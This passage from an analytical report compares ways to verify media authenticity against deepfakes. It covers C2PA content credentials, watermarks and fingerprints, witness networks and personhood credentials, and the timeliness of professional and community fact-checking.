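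Early C2PA certification, however, relied partly on the applicant's word. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) describes an initial phase with two levels of assurance, in which applicants declared for themselves that they met the requirements. Requiring full audits would have been complex and would have delayed the launch.

The World Privacy Forum, a research group, raises a more basic objection. C2PA says it doesn't judge whether content is true, but the group points out that C2PA's approved authorities still decide which signals count as trusted. It also warns that the absence of a record can lower trust in a file. The first point is correct, but the problem seems hard to avoid because a signature system with no gatekeeper would be useless against impostors. It is therefore important that small toolmakers can get approval and that outsiders can see who was refused.

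Under the current rules, the main signature identifies only the camera or program that produced the record, so a signed picture from a Sony camera doesn't identify the photographer. A publisher that wants to vouch for a picture adds a second signature, called an identity assertion, with its own certificate. A separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group, wrote the rules for these assertions.

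IPTC maintains the list that checking tools use to recognise news publishers. Its members include the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, Agence France-Presse and the German broadcasters WDR and Deutsche Welle. Under rules that IPTC updated on November 2, 2026, a publisher needs a credential from IPTC and, in most cases, a certificate from one of five named authorities. The organisation's name must match on both. IPTC won't list a certificate that a software vendor uses to sign for several clients, because every client would then appear to be a verified publisher.

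The list confirms who a publisher is, but IPTC doesn't judge the publisher's editorial position, so a partisan outlet could qualify and sign a misleading story. The list does protect against impersonation of the kind the BBC suffered in 2022. The forger could copy the BBC's logo but couldn't have produced its signature without stealing its key.

### Combining records, watermarks and fingerprints

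Since records are easy to lose, C2PA lets publishers back them up in two ways. A watermark can hold an identification number that leads to a copy of the record stored online. A fingerprint is a code that software computes from how a picture looks. Unlike the hash in a signature, it stays the same after small changes to the picture, so a tool can use it to search a database for similar pictures.

Young and colleagues worked out how much each combination can be trusted. They assumed favorable conditions, in which a company such as Microsoft generates an image on its own servers, signs it, adds a watermark, and stores the record and the fingerprint. They then listed 60 combinations of results that a checker might find after various attacks and errors. Only 20 justified high confidence, and all 20 fell into the two situations in the first two rows below.

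| What the checker finds | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Valid record attached, and its hash matches the file | High |
| No record attached, but a watermark leads to a stored record whose hash matches | High |
| No record attached, and a watermark leads to a stored record whose hash doesn't match | Low |
| No record attached or watermark recovered, but the fingerprint matches a stored one | Lowest |
| None of the three | No conclusion |

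The report expects most files to end up in the last row until more people use the standard.

The second row is less helpful than it looks because it covers only a picture that has lost its record but is otherwise unchanged. Social media platforms often change an image's size or quality as well, and C2PA notes that this alters the underlying data even when nobody can see a difference. The watermark may survive, but the hash won't match, so the result drops to low confidence.

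Young and colleagues recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results, or at least clearly mark less certain ones, and that forensic investigators get access to the rest. They worry about tricks that a simple label would make worse. For example, someone could use an AI tool to change an unimportant corner of a genuine photograph, and a checker that read only the watermark might then label the whole picture AI-generated. A full record could show a thumbnail of the original and the area that changed, so viewers could see that the edit was trivial.

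Caution about low-confidence matches makes sense for automatic labels in a busy feed. But a fact-checker could learn a lot from such a match, because the stored record might include a thumbnail to compare with the copy. Fingerprint matches need human review anyway, since two different pictures can produce the same code.

### The trouble with offline devices

The best results in the Microsoft analysis apply to images generated and signed in a well-guarded data centre. But news photographs come from cameras and phones, often in places with a poor connection. According to the analysis, a conventional offline device can't provide high-confidence provenance.

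Signed records are harder to secure on a personal computer than in a data centre. Trusted administrators protect the signing software and its key in a data centre, but the owner of a personal computer can alter almost any program on it, and might get the signing software to approve a false statement. The signature would be valid and the hash would match, so a checking tool couldn't tell from the file that the record was wrong.

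The report's remedy is a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware that holds the key and assembles the record where the owner can't interfere. Phones are fairly well suited to this, because Android and iOS can already detect whether someone has bypassed their protections and confirm that the expected software is running. Some expensive cameras have secure chips. Personal computers are the hardest case, and many applications would need substantial redesign.

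Version 2.3 of the standard lets a certificate reflect how secure the device is, so an app could treat a well-protected phone differently from a laptop. Nobody has yet settled how to show this security level to the public. Young and colleagues also expect sophisticated attackers, including states, to be able to defeat records, watermarks and fingerprints.

Provenance technology is most reliable for AI images whose makers are willing to label them, but the case for it depends mostly on genuine recordings. The report says that "certifying reality" has to be a priority, and secure cameras and phones probably matter more for that than better watermarks.

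### Signing the journalist's checks

Many important pictures will reach newsrooms without a signed record of origin for years to come. For such pictures, the BBC has tried signing its own verification work. *Embedding transparency, enhancing trust* (Marcus, 2024) describes how BBC journalists compare an image with other sources, check the metadata, location and weather, and search for earlier copies. The BBC then puts a summary of those checks into a Content Credential and attaches it to the published image. One of the first stories to include one was about armed gangs storming a prison in Haiti.

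This makes the record more like a fact-check. An ordinary camera record would show which device took the Haiti footage, whereas the BBC's could include its journalists' reasons for believing that the footage showed Haiti. If someone reposted the footage with the record intact, that explanation would go with it. The signature would prove that the explanation came from the BBC, but readers would still have to decide whether the journalists were right.

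The method also suits the way newsrooms work. Participants at the Toronto summit discussed a framework, developed with more than 20 media organisations, that keeps material from an organisation's own verified sources separate from outside material. Journalists must check outside material by hand before adding it to the trusted collection, and the organisation adds its signature at publication.

The BBC launched the idea as a limited trial, and IPTC's *What is Media Provenance?* reports a very positive early response from surveyed users. Although the BBC helped to found C2PA, the practice doesn't seem to have become routine there. IPTC's *BBC News*, an automated survey of 20 articles from late September and early October 2026, found no C2PA records on their lead images. The sample is tiny, and the service that delivers the BBC's images may have removed some records before they reached readers.

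## The case for many independent witnesses

Content Credentials work only when a checking tool accepts the signer's certificate, so someone has to choose which certificate authorities to trust. Instead of giving anyone that job, supporters of witness networks want many people and institutions to vouch for an item separately, so that one stolen key or corrupt official can't spoil the evidence. In *Analogies for a Decentralized Web of Trust*, Simon compares the idea to a criminal trial, where any one witness may be biased or bribed, but getting many witnesses to tell the same lie is far harder. Simon works at Starling Lab, a research centre with roots at Stanford and the University of Southern California that has built several archives on this principle.

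Witnesses can also help with the caption, since people who were there may know that someone staged the scene.

### What a third witness adds

Suppose each of three witnesses would wrongly vouch for a fake 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will vouch for the same fake only 0.1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three rely on one source, they are right or wrong together, and the figure is 10 percent, the same as for a single witness.

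A checker often can't tell which case applies. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the three share a source. The chance that they all vouch for a fake is then 1.09 percent (0.1 × 10 percent + 0.9 × 0.1 percent), nearly eleven times the figure for independent witnesses. With ten witnesses it is still about 1 percent, because almost all the risk comes from the possible shared source. The checker would do better to ask the first three where they got their information than to look for seven more. A hundred people reposting the altered picture of Nafisa Fai's flag would have counted as one witness, and a guest who had filmed the speech from another table would have been a second.

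### Vouching for keys

The oldest working network of this kind is the web of trust. Phil Zimmermann described it in 1992 in the manual for PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a program for encrypting and signing messages. Anyone can create a key and put the BBC's name on it, so PGP users need to check who owns a key. They meet, check one another's identities, and sign one another's keys.

Each user also decides how much to trust each person they know to check keys carefully. Under the usual rule, described in a Linux Foundation guide to PGP, the program accepts a key as valid if one fully trusted person or at least three marginally trusted people have signed it.

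An editor might receive a video signed with the key of a photographer they have never met. The editor's program accepts the key if a fully trusted colleague has signed it, or if three marginally trusted acquaintances have. Those three signatures are good evidence if each acquaintance knows the photographer separately. But if all three met an impostor at the same event and looked at the same forged passport, the program still counts three signatures, even though they rest on the same mistake.

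A chain of signatures in PGP's "web of trust" extends trust less far than the name suggests. Nakamoto Institute's *PGP Web of Trust Misconceptions* points out that a chain of four people linking a user to a stranger helps only if the user already knows and trusts all four.

The developers of Linux, the open-source operating system, use a web of trust in their daily work. According to *Kernel developer PGP keyring*, the project accepts a new developer's key only if someone already in the keyring has signed it, so every key can be traced back to the head maintainer, Linus Torvalds. The system works partly because it has a centre and its members have good reasons to meet.

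Few other groups have both, and PGP remained a specialist tool. In 2022, thirty years after Zimmermann's manual, the largest group of keys linked by signatures had about 60,000 members. New users have to find people who will check their identity, usually in person, which is difficult in a remote area. They also have to judge how careful each acquaintance is. If they lose their secret key, they can't read messages encrypted for it. Public signatures reveal who has met whom, which could endanger a journalist's sources.

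Even the Linux kernel developers may give up their web of trust. In their October 2026 talk *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026) called it "neither scalable nor private" and proposed replacing it with private digital credentials held by developers. In February, LF Decentralized Trust's *LF Member Summit 2026* (2026) had described the replacement as already being implemented, but in October its supporters were still arguing for its adoption.

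### Archives in several places

Starling Lab's archives protect the record itself. In 2022 the lab and Hala Systems, a social enterprise, gathered evidence of attacks on schools in Kharkiv, Ukraine, for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). Simon describes the work in *New Evidence Techniques Document Bombed Ukrainian Schools For ICC*. They began with 144 Telegram posts that showed artillery fire at places researchers could identify. They saved the relevant posts as working copies of the web pages, and both organisations signed the copies. Local people then photographed two of the schools with ProofMode, a phone app that records details such as time and place and registers each picture's hash with outside parties.

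The team recorded the hashes on two blockchains. A blockchain is a public ledger held by many computers, in which each block of entries includes a hash of the previous block. Changing an old entry would break the link to the next block, and other people's copies would expose the change. The team stored the encrypted files in a commercial data centre and on two storage networks that spread data across many operators.

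The USC Shoah Foundation (2022) described the first dossier as a world first for a court submission, but it went to the prosecutor's office and no judge has had to rule on it. After a second submission in January 2023, the team briefed investigators, who were unfamiliar with the techniques. Simon concedes that the ICC's permissive rules of evidence don't strictly require the extra protection. Starling Lab's *Project Dokaz*, a timeline that runs to January 2026, lists briefings and citations in United Nations reports but no court ruling. The project showed that a small team can build such an archive in wartime, but it has not yet shown that the archive helps to win a case.

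In 1992 Ron Haviv photographed a soldier in Bosnia with his boot raised over civilians who were later found dead. The general in charge of the soldier's unit denied what the picture showed, and in 2014 it circulated again with a caption saying that the soldier was Ukrainian. Rose's *Creating the First Cryptographic Archive for a War Crimes Investigation* describes how reporters spent 11 months investigating the soldier's identity while Starling Lab preserved nearly 2,000 documents, 40 key images and 183 web archives in an archive for *Rolling Stone*. The lab digitized Haviv's original slide and registered its hash. It also filmed Haviv confirming which slide was the original, something a hash registered decades later couldn't have shown.

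Hours after the story appeared, the man the reporters had identified made his Instagram account private, but the archive had already saved most of it. Local prosecutors reopened the case within days. The reporting was probably the main reason, but the archive kept evidence available to the prosecutors that the public could no longer see.

In Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, the main problem was getting recordings out. During and after the 2020–22 war, local journalists and health workers collected photos, videos and testimony under a communications blackout, and couriers carried the drives abroad. According to Starling Lab's *Beyond the Blackout*, the team hashed every file, signed the list with a PGP key and recorded a time stamp on the Bitcoin blockchain. It kept copies on laptops in Tigray and the United States, on an external drive and with a Swiss cloud service. The team ran into errors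 when encrypting large files with PGP, so it switched to the laptops' built-in encryption because it considered human error the greatest threat to the data.

The Tigray team acknowledges that its record doesn't document a file's journey from the original phone to the team's laptop. If someone altered a video on the way, the archive would preserve the altered version. The same limit applies to any archive of this kind. Storing the same hash on seven ledgers makes one witness's statement very hard to change later, but it adds no evidence that the statement was true.

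Starling Lab has built a prototype that comes closer to real independence. When a researcher uses its "Witness Server" to save a web page, several institutions each save a version from different places and with different software. Simon treats differences between the versions as useful information, since a site may show different things to visitors in different countries. Agreement between the versions is strong evidence of what was on the page, but not that a video on the page is genuine, because every institution would save the same fake.

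A second prototype, Authenticated Attributes, lets institutions sign separate statements about an item, such as where a photograph was taken. Readers could then weigh each statement by the reputation of its signer. This would suit verification well if the institutions did their own checks, but several signatures based on the same geolocation would again amount to one witness.

### Ledgers that would judge claims

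Some proposals would use a ledger to settle disputes as well as store records. Shapiro, Alpturer and colleagues (2024), in *I Wasn’t There*, report on a Princeton workshop that considered how this might work. Someone who wanted to show that a video was genuine would post the claim and supporting evidence on a blockchain. Paid participants, called validators, would examine the evidence and vote.

Some claims are easy to prove. A photographer who posts a picture's hash today can keep the picture private until next year and still prove that it existed when the hash was posted. The time stamps in Content Credentials offer similar proof.

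Deciding whether a video is a deepfake is much harder, because no calculation on the ledger can settle it. Validators would receive money to hire a forensic expert, but Shapiro and colleagues recognize that validators might keep the money and vote at random. They suggest paying more to validators with a good reputation and fining those in the minority. The fine seems likely to backfire. A validator with good evidence against the majority view would lose money by voting according to that evidence, so the safest policy would be to guess how the others will vote. The votes would then lose the independence that was the reason for having many validators.

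Workshop participants also considered ignoring any picture without a camera's signature. Shapiro and colleagues warn that this would deter whistle-blowers, since the signature might identify them.

### One person, many accounts

A forger with three accounts can pose as three independent witnesses and vouch for a fake. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. AI makes it easier, because one person can now give hundreds of accounts their own writing style, photographs and history. PGP users are fairly well protected because they count only the signatures of people they have chosen to trust, but a network that accepts testimony from strangers loses that protection.

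Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, cites a proof by John Douceur that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority to certify identities. Such a network can only make them harder, for instance by checking who is connected to whom.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that proves an account belongs to a real person without revealing which person. The proposal requires that an issuer give each eligible person at most one credential, and that nobody can link the holder's activity on different services, even if the services and the issuer work together.

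A state could, for example, offer a credential to everyone with a tax number. When the holder joins a service, their phone uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that they have a valid credential without revealing the information behind it. The service receives a pseudonym that works only there. If the holder tries to open a second account, the service can recognise the pseudonym and refuse. Adler and colleagues argue that AI can't imitate a person offline or break good cryptography, so a credential that requires an offline check should keep bots out.

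For a witness network, this would establish that three accounts belong to three people. It wouldn't show that any of them saw the event, or rule out that all three got the story from the same post. It would also prevent witnesses from taking a good reputation from one service to another unless they gave up some anonymity.

Parts of this already exist. World, a private company's project, scans people's irises and by its own count has verified about 18 million people. CIVICUS's *Identity, Trust and Human Verification* describes two alternatives: BrightID, in which people vouch for one another, and Proof of Humanity, which uses short videos that other people can challenge. Proof of Humanity must be getting harder to defend, since generators can make short videos of people who don't exist.

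EU law requires every member state to offer residents a digital wallet with identity data unique to each person. Porcelli proposes that one registered issuer check this data and give each person a limited supply of anonymous tokens to use on websites. The issuer would sign the tokens without seeing them, so it couldn't recognise them later. The limit would hold only if the wallets allowed each person only one pseudonym with the issuer.

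### Objections to personhood credentials

The first check can require very sensitive data, such as iris scans, and World's later checks raise the same concern. According to *BioBind* (2026), one of World's face checks runs on the user's phone, but a draft design, as it stood on October 31, 2026, would use a protected cloud server that has access to the raw biometric data. Even a credential that reveals nothing doesn't hide the user's network address, which can often be traced. Someone who has filmed police violence might reasonably decide that the risk is too great.

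Many people couldn't get a credential. Adler and colleagues note that around 850 million people have no official identity document, and that a hostile government could suppress dissent by limiting access to credentials. They also worry that people would dismiss true statements from anyone without a credential, much as the liar's dividend leads people to dismiss real recordings. This is a serious problem for a witness network, because the people with the best footage of a state's crimes may be the ones that state refuses to give a credential.

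Having several issuers would reduce the power of any one government or company. But the limit of one credential per person applies to each issuer separately, so a person who qualified with five issuers could hold five credentials, and a service that accepted all of them might count that person as five witnesses.

People can also rent out their credentials. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *Compressed to 0*, studied Idena, a network that made members prove periodically that they were unique humans and paid them rewards. Idena kept bots out, but many members were acting on someone else's instructions. Between its launch in August 2019 and a crisis in May 2022, hidden pools of accounts formed, most of them run by "puppeteers" who at best paid real people to take the tests. Three entities came to control about 19 percent of accounts and 24 percent of rewards, according to a summary of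 the study, *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*.

*zk-X509* (2026) explains that no cryptographic method can stop holders from willingly letting someone else use their credentials. Idena's rewards gave puppeteers a financial motive that an unpaid network of witnesses would not, although a government or a campaign might pay for other reasons. Credentials would still make a fake crowd harder to assemble, since a forger would have to recruit a person for each account. That should hinder someone who needs 10,000 accounts much more than someone who needs three witnesses.

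## The case for shared verification institutions

A personhood credential can show that three accounts belong to three people, but someone still has to ask those people what they saw and check their answers. Supporters of shared verification institutions would give that job to organisations with published standards and a reputation to lose, and have newsrooms split the cost. Their strongest argument is that trust in recordings has always depended more on accountable people than on anything in the file or how many users approve of it.

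### Recordings as a check on testimony

The best-known account of what people lose when they stop trusting recordings comes from philosophy. In outline, Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues as follows:

1. People depend heavily on testimony, meaning what others tell them, for their knowledge of the world.
2. Relying on testimony is reasonable partly because speakers pay a price for abusing it. Someone who keeps passing on falsehoods gets a reputation as a liar or a fool.
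3. Recordings raise that price, because they can expose a false account.
4. They can do this because a recording has more authority than testimony. It lets viewers see or hear the event for themselves.
5. Once convincing fakes are common, people have good reason to doubt any recording, so a recording becomes only as reliable as the person who supplies it.
6. Recordings can then no longer keep testimony honest, and people have less reason to tell the truth.

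Richard Nixon's fall illustrates the third premise. Nixon and his aides denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up. Then a tape from June 1972 revealed him ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry, and he resigned within weeks. Rini thinks it matters more that people who know a phone might be recording have a reason to be careful about what they say, even if they aren't honest by nature.

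For the fourth premise, Rini recalls seeing an 1857 painting of a temple at Agrigento, in Sicily, and feeling that something was wrong with it. A photograph confirmed that the view in the painting doesn't exist. The painter had rearranged the scene to improve the composition, which an ordinary photograph doesn't allow.

The argument holds as long as a public figure can plausibly deny a real recording, even if nobody falls for a fake. Rini calls such an episode a "backstop crisis" and expects that after several of them people will wonder whether each new recording is real.

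An obvious objection is that people have known for decades that anyone can alter a photograph with Photoshop, yet they still mostly trust one another's word. Rini replies that video has helped sustain trust in photographs, because people ask for footage when a picture looks doubtful. Video also feels more like real life than a still picture does, so losing faith in it may be more of a shock. Forgers can also now produce so many fakes that people give up on judging any of them.

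Rini's other reply concerns speed. In 2016 a reporter accused Donald Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, of grabbing her arm. The campaign answered that none of the more than 100 cameras and reporters present had captured it. Reporters then found two videos of it, shot from different angles. The videos were convincing because hardly anyone believed a forger could produce two matching fakes overnight.

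### Were recordings ever independent of people?

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, rejects the fourth premise. Someone who reads a thermometer trusts that whoever designed, made and maintained it did the job properly, even though they aren't trusting any particular person. On this view, someone who watches a recording likewise relies on a whole practice of filming, editing and publishing, which is reliable as long as it has sensible norms and people enforce them. Deceptive deepfakes break those norms and so make video less reliable, but only by degree, since misleading edits and false captions already did the same.

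The history of news photography supports this. From the 1840s to the 1880s, most photographs in illustrated newspapers were copies made by hand, often with embellishments. After the Paris Commune fell in 1871, the photographer Eugène Appert sold montages of the Commune's atrocities, which he made by posing actors and replacing their heads with those of Commune members. In 1898, the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "everybody 'fakes'," and film of that year's Spanish-American War included naval battles staged with toy boats.

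By the late 1890s reporters had made a commitment to facts part of their professional identity, and news photographers later did the same. The photographers promised the public the truth and used "faker" as an insult for colleagues who altered their pictures. Neither better cameras nor this commitment ended faking, but the commitment made it a breach of professional standards.

Habgood-Coote's paper does not champion fact-checkers, however, and it criticises responses to deepfakes that only support established news organisations and ignore why people distrust them.

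### Both arguments after Sora and Veo

Some of Habgood-Coote's reassurance is now out of date. In 2023 it was fair to say that most deepfakes were unconvincing and that good ones took skill, many images and often an impersonator. Newer models such as OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3 generate long, coherent scenes with matching speech. In *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, Wojciak and anlen (2025), who work at the human rights video organisation WITNESS, describe a video of a synthetic news anchor discussing a referendum in Ecuador as one of the most convincing AI news videos their team had seen.

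A bigger difficulty is that the old norms applied to people with careers. A newspaper could dismiss a photographer who faked a picture, but someone who posts generated videos anonymously has no job to lose and can return under another name. Norms can keep the work of a recognisable profession reliable, but they do little to make clips posted by strangers reliable.

Rini was right to expect more denials. WITNESS (2026) reports that in about a third of the cases its deepfake specialists analysed, someone had falsely labelled authentic media as AI-generated. The specialists take on unusually difficult cases, so the figure doesn't show how common such denials are. But it does mean the specialists spend much of their time defending real recordings.

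Recordings still have some authority. When the Oregon newsroom wrongly called the video of Nafisa Fai's upside-down flag a deepfake, further images of the event disproved its story within a day. It is harder to tell whether people have become less truthful now that they can dismiss a recording, which is the effect Rini fears most.

Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) described Rini's fear as a public "leaning only on the reputation of the messenger". If Habgood-Coote is right, people have always relied on something similar. Either way, they need messengers whose record they can inspect and who face consequences for their mistakes. The Oregon newsroom had to withdraw its story under its own name. By contrast, a user who rates a false note as helpful loses very little, and a signature on a staged photograph remains valid even after everyone knows it was staged.

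### Fact-checkers with published standards

The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) tries to make fact-checkers accountable. IFCN members commit to being non-partisan, disclosing their sources and methods, and correcting errors openly, and they have to pass an independent assessment (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026, *Fact-checking at a crossroads*). The European Fact-Checking Standards Network has its own code and more than 60 verified members (EFCSN, 2026). A code lets readers compare what an organisation does with what it promised, though it can't guarantee that a verdict is right.

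Professional fact-checkers can examine only a tiny share of what people post. Full Fact, a British charity, told Meta's Oversight Board that on any given day there are more than 200,000 claims it could check. Its AI tools narrow these to about 30, and a predictive model then estimates which could do the most harm, based on whether enough people would believe the claim and be able and motivated to act on it. In India, BOOM published 1,067 fact-checks in 2025, or about three a day, and 219 of them covered AI-generated content, up from 108 the year before (Chowdhury, 2026, *BOOM Annual Report 2025*).

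Because capacity is so limited, it matters a great deal which claims are checked, and professionals have an advantage over crowds in choosing them. Birdwatch users tended to check posts from the other political side. X used to ask contributors how much harm a post might do, but Full Fact says X dropped the question in 2024.

### Specialists for the hardest cases

Few newsrooms employ anyone who can analyse a suspicious voice recording. In March 2023 WITNESS launched the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists, fact-checkers and human rights defenders with forensic experts. It has since opened its first regional branch, in Brazil, to detect manipulated media that could distort the country's October 2026 election, according to WITNESS's *News and Events*.

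A 2025 case from Bolivia shows what the experts add. The Force received audio of an alleged WhatsApp conversation in which former president Evo Morales planned to disrupt the elections. The file was a recording of the leaked audio playing on another device, which made signs of AI harder to detect. Detection tools were also less accurate because their training data lacked Bolivian Spanish.

A linguist and native Spanish speaker studied the speech rhythms and grammar of a Morales recording, apparently the same one, and helped confirm that it was authentic. The Force gives its assessments to local journalists and fact-checkers, who have to cover the rest in their published stories. Here, they would need to establish when the conversation took place and whether Morales's words amounted to a plan.

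The Force's experts also catch the software's mistakes. In Georgia, a detection tool flagged a video presented as evidence in a legal case against protesters. The experts saw that the tool had reacted to blurring and a red circle, which an editor had added to draw attention to a detail. An unexplained "AI" result could have discredited the video without good reason.

WITNESS found that some of the most advanced detection tools gave no reliable result in 36 percent of its cases. Many detectors look for faces, for example, so they are of little use on footage of explosions. But Wojciak and anlen report that experts who didn't know the local language had to rely on the tools alone. Some experts also chose not to watch extremely graphic footage submitted by a human rights group.

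An alliance of Indian fact-checkers and other organisations set up the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which opened a WhatsApp tipline in March 2024, before that year's general election. Anyone can forward a suspicious audio or video message and ask whether it contains AI-generated material. The service began in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu, with help from fact-checkers and digital labs, according to DT Next's *MCA, Meta partner to launch WhatsApp tipline to detect deepfakes in India*. The World Economic Forum (2024) called it a unique resource in India.

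Unlike community notes, a tipline can reach private messages. But early demand for the MCA's tipline was modest for a country of India's size. TimesTech's *MCA’s WhatsApp tipline has emerged as trusted resource to combat AI-generated misinformation*, a promotional article, reports only "hundreds of messages".

### Coalitions and volunteers

Newsrooms can also investigate together. Before the French presidential election of 2017, more than 30 of them joined CrossCheck, which the nonprofit First Draft coordinated. They looked into rumours and put their names to the findings they agreed with, so a reader who distrusted one newspaper might see a rival's name on the same report. The additional names strengthen the evidence only if those newsrooms did some checking of their own.

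Taiwan's Cofacts combines volunteer and professional fact-checking. People forward suspicious messages to its chatbot on the messaging app LINE. Volunteers write replies with sources, which can include professional fact-checks, and other users rate them. If a message has come up before, the chatbot can send the existing reply at once. Unlike a note on X, a reply doesn't need approval from people who usually disagree with each other to become visible.

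Andy Zhao and Mor Naaman compared Cofacts with professional fact-checkers in Taiwan and found that the Cofacts volunteers often answered faster and covered a different range of issues. This suggests that a crowd can be quick when it doesn't have to wait for consensus, but Cofacts also loses the protection that consensus gives against one-sided answers.

### How much do crowds rely on professionals?

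Part of the case for funding verification institutions is that crowds draw on their work. Full Fact cites research that found fact-checkers were the third most-cited source in notes that users proposed on X, with one in every 27 notes linking to them. Notes with these links were also more likely to appear, and appeared faster.

Full Fact's conclusion that Community Notes is "deeply reliant" on fact-checking doesn't follow from the figures alone, since 26 of every 27 proposed notes had no link to a fact-check. Bozkurt and colleagues cite a study in which the most common sources were X itself and Wikipedia. Notes that link to fact-checks are published faster, but the links may not be the cause. Fact-checkers may favour claims with clear evidence, and raters would find those easier to agree on even without a link.

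Counting links can also understate how much notes depend on professional fact-checkers, because a note might cite a newspaper article that drew on a fact-check. Bozkurt and colleagues cite work by Borenstein and others showing that notes often draw on professional fact-checks for complex or hard-to-verify claims. So even if only a small share of notes rely on fact-checks, that share could include many of the notes that contributors would struggle to write alone.

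Bozkurt and colleagues also interviewed 29 fact-checkers between May and September 2025, from IFCN member organisations operating in 41 countries. One called community notes "a good idea that has been badly implemented", and many of the others agreed. Some monitored notes to learn which claims were spreading or to find early leads. But they complained that nobody can tell who writes and rates the notes or what standards apply. A participant in Southeast Asia rarely saw notes on X.

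The interviewees wanted crowds to handle simple claims, such as an old picture presented as new, and professionals to investigate claims that were contested or dangerous. They have an interest in this arrangement, because platforms have used notes as a reason to stop paying them. But Bozkurt and colleagues cite other research which finds that the work already tends to divide this way.

### A fast lane for fact-checkers

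Bozkurt and colleagues turn the interviewees' ideas into a design. Users flag posts, and an AI system sorts them. Contributors write notes on the simpler posts with help from AI, while fact-checkers investigate complex or high-stakes claims. Contributors can pass a post to the fact-checkers if it proves too hard.

Full Fact suggests using AI to merge unpublished notes on the same topic into a single "Super Note", written clearly enough to win votes from different sides. In a small experiment that Bozkurt and colleagues cite, people rated notes from such a system as more helpful than the best existing ones. The interviewees were open to AI drafting notes but wanted a person to make the final decision, because they had seen AI tools invent sources.

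Full Fact also wants a fast track, involving experts, for critical threats. One version would let a certified fact-checker's note appear immediately, without waiting for the bridging algorithm. During a riot, that could get a correction to people in time to affect what they do.

The objection is that this brings back the gatekeepers that crowds were meant to replace. Someone would have to decide which fact-checkers to certify and which claims were urgent. The fast lane would also matter most on divisive subjects, where many people already think fact-checkers favour one side. If they saw professional verdicts under the Community Notes name, they might stop trusting the ordinary notes too.

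To limit the damage, the platform could show the fact-checker's name, label the note as provisional and let the crowd vote it down later. It could also publish how often each fact-checker's notes were voted down, so that a biased one would build up a visible record. Provisional notes seem worth trying in emergencies, when a correction that waits for agreement may come too late to help. They are much harder to justify for ordinary political arguments, where a day's delay does less harm and the suspicion of bias is strongest.

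### The Princeton proposals

*Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton report based on a workshop of journalists, researchers and technologists, explains why newsrooms struggle to verify media separately. Fakes are cheap to make and getting cheaper, checking them is slow, and anyone can easily dismiss a true report.

One example is a photograph of what seemed to be part of an Iranian missile outside a school. Showing that the photograph is genuine takes considerable work and still doesn't show that the fragment came from an Iranian missile. *The New York Times* asked experts whether it did. But a reporter now has to consider whether the expert on a video call is a real person and whether the website of the expert's institution is genuine.

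The most ambitious of the report's eight recommendations is to build shared verification infrastructure, comparable to the wire services that once pooled newsrooms' reporting. Schellmann and colleagues name First Draft, the Global Investigative Journalism Network and the open-source investigators at Bellingcat as models that others could scale up. They also propose clearinghouses that would keep testing verification tools and share what works, so that each newsroom doesn't have to find out for itself.

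Two recommendations are for technologists. They should involve journalists early when designing tools, and they should develop a reliable way to confirm that a source is human. The rest are for journalists. Reporters should use AI to cross-check claims in large datasets, but with its limits in mind. Newsrooms need to explain verification more clearly to readers and find ways to show who a source is without endangering anyone's privacy. They should also use platforms to reach people without becoming dependent on those platforms.

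Sharing tools and test results looks like the easiest place to start, because it saves every newsroom work and doesn't require them to agree on a verdict. A full verification service would need permanent staff, and the report doesn't say who would pay them.

### Who pays, and who listens?

A wire service could charge newspapers for its stories, but fact-checks are harder to sell because they do the most good when everyone can read them for free. Full Fact says nearly all the major chatbots use its findings within hours of publication, sometimes without credit.

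Platforms used to cover part of the cost, but Meta's US programme has ended. Other funding can be small. According to an announcement that Bozkurt and colleagues cite, the IFCN's Global Fact Check Fund awarded $2 million to 20 groups in 15 countries in 2025, an average of $100,000 each. WITNESS says in its *Expression of interest* that expanding the Force depends on resources and on how much its partners can take on.

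Fact-checkers also lose reach when a platform stops working with them. Meta's labels showed people corrections as they saw the claim, and reached more people than any fact-checker's own website could. But a platform can restrict the fact-checkers who rely on it, and Meta didn't let its partners flag politicians. India's tipline also depends on Meta, which helped to launch it and owns WhatsApp.

Careful checking would still be slow with more money. Wojciak and anlen say proving a recording authentic is far harder than showing one is fake, so the people who most need help against a false denial may wait the longest. Enough specialists can work on several cases at once, but each case still needs someone who knows the language and the place.

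Many people also distrust the institutions. Schellmann and colleagues cite surveys showing that trust in traditional media has fallen overall, and much more among conservatives. They suggest that newsrooms learn from independent creators, who explain their reporting as they go and answer critics directly. That might win over people who doubt a newsroom's methods, but probably not those who think the newsroom sides with their political opponents.

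Lusoli, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verification*, call fact-checking "necessary but insufficient" because people also judge what is authentic by how it feels and who shares it. They describe research on popular Vietnamese diaspora news channels, whose audiences found presenters credible because they seemed sincere and shared the community's values. A fact-checker from outside that community would start at a disadvantage, even with strong evidence.

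## Do corrections arrive in time and reach the right posts?

A correction can help only the people who see it, and posts reach much of their audience early. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, tracked 237,677 posts on X for which someone had written a note. Posts that eventually displayed a note took an average of 6.25 hours to collect half the reposts they received in their first 36 hours. The notes took a median of 18.1 hours to appear, and a mean of 61.4 hours.

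The delay was similar a year later. In *The trust-consensus paradox*, De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) found a median delay of 15.6 hours for posts between March 2024 and March 2025. They work at ISD, a group that researches extremism and disinformation.

Someone has to write the note, and then raters have to agree on it. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports that the median wait for a first note on health posts was 10.4 hours, and that raters took another 7.2 hours to reach a verdict. In *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), the later contributors wrote a note, the longer raters took to approve it and the less often they did so.

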